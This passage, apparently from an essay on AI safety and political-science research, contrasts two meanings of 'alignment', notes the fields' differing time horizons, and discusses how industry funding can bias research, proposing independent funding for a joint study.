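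"Alignment" causes similar confusion. AI safety researchers often use it to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. *The political economy of AI* uses it to mean matching an algorithm's objectives to the welfare of society. It argues that this requires democratic control because people want different things. A recommender that maximises its owner's advertising revenue as intended could be aligned in the first sense and badly misaligned in the second. The researchers would need to specify whose goals they mean.

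The fields also work at different speeds. AI safety researchers may ask what could happen by 2035, while Persily and Tucker call even an attempt to take stock in the summer of 2026 "necessarily fraught". Academic studies also age quickly. Seyedin and colleagues published their simulation in August 2026, but the models they tested included GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Long-range forecasts would be more useful to political scientists if they included predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how many caseworkers a government will have replaced by 2028.

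Industry funding is a particular problem for research on industry influence. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. The companies may have chosen researchers who already agreed with them, but readers of the reviews would have been misled either way.

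Research on AI and politics also has financial ties. Srinivasan and Patapati ran their simulation on computers provided by Google. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues received support from the German government and from Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. By contrast, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges grants from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, whose fortune came from the car industry. There is no sign that any of these funders changed a result.

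The joint study would be more credible if it had public or foundation funding, committed before anyone knew the results, and if no company could veto publication. Researchers would still want some evidence that only companies have, such as a company's own estimate of what a rule would cost it. A company could refuse to share this evidence, or stop sharing it after an unwelcome finding.
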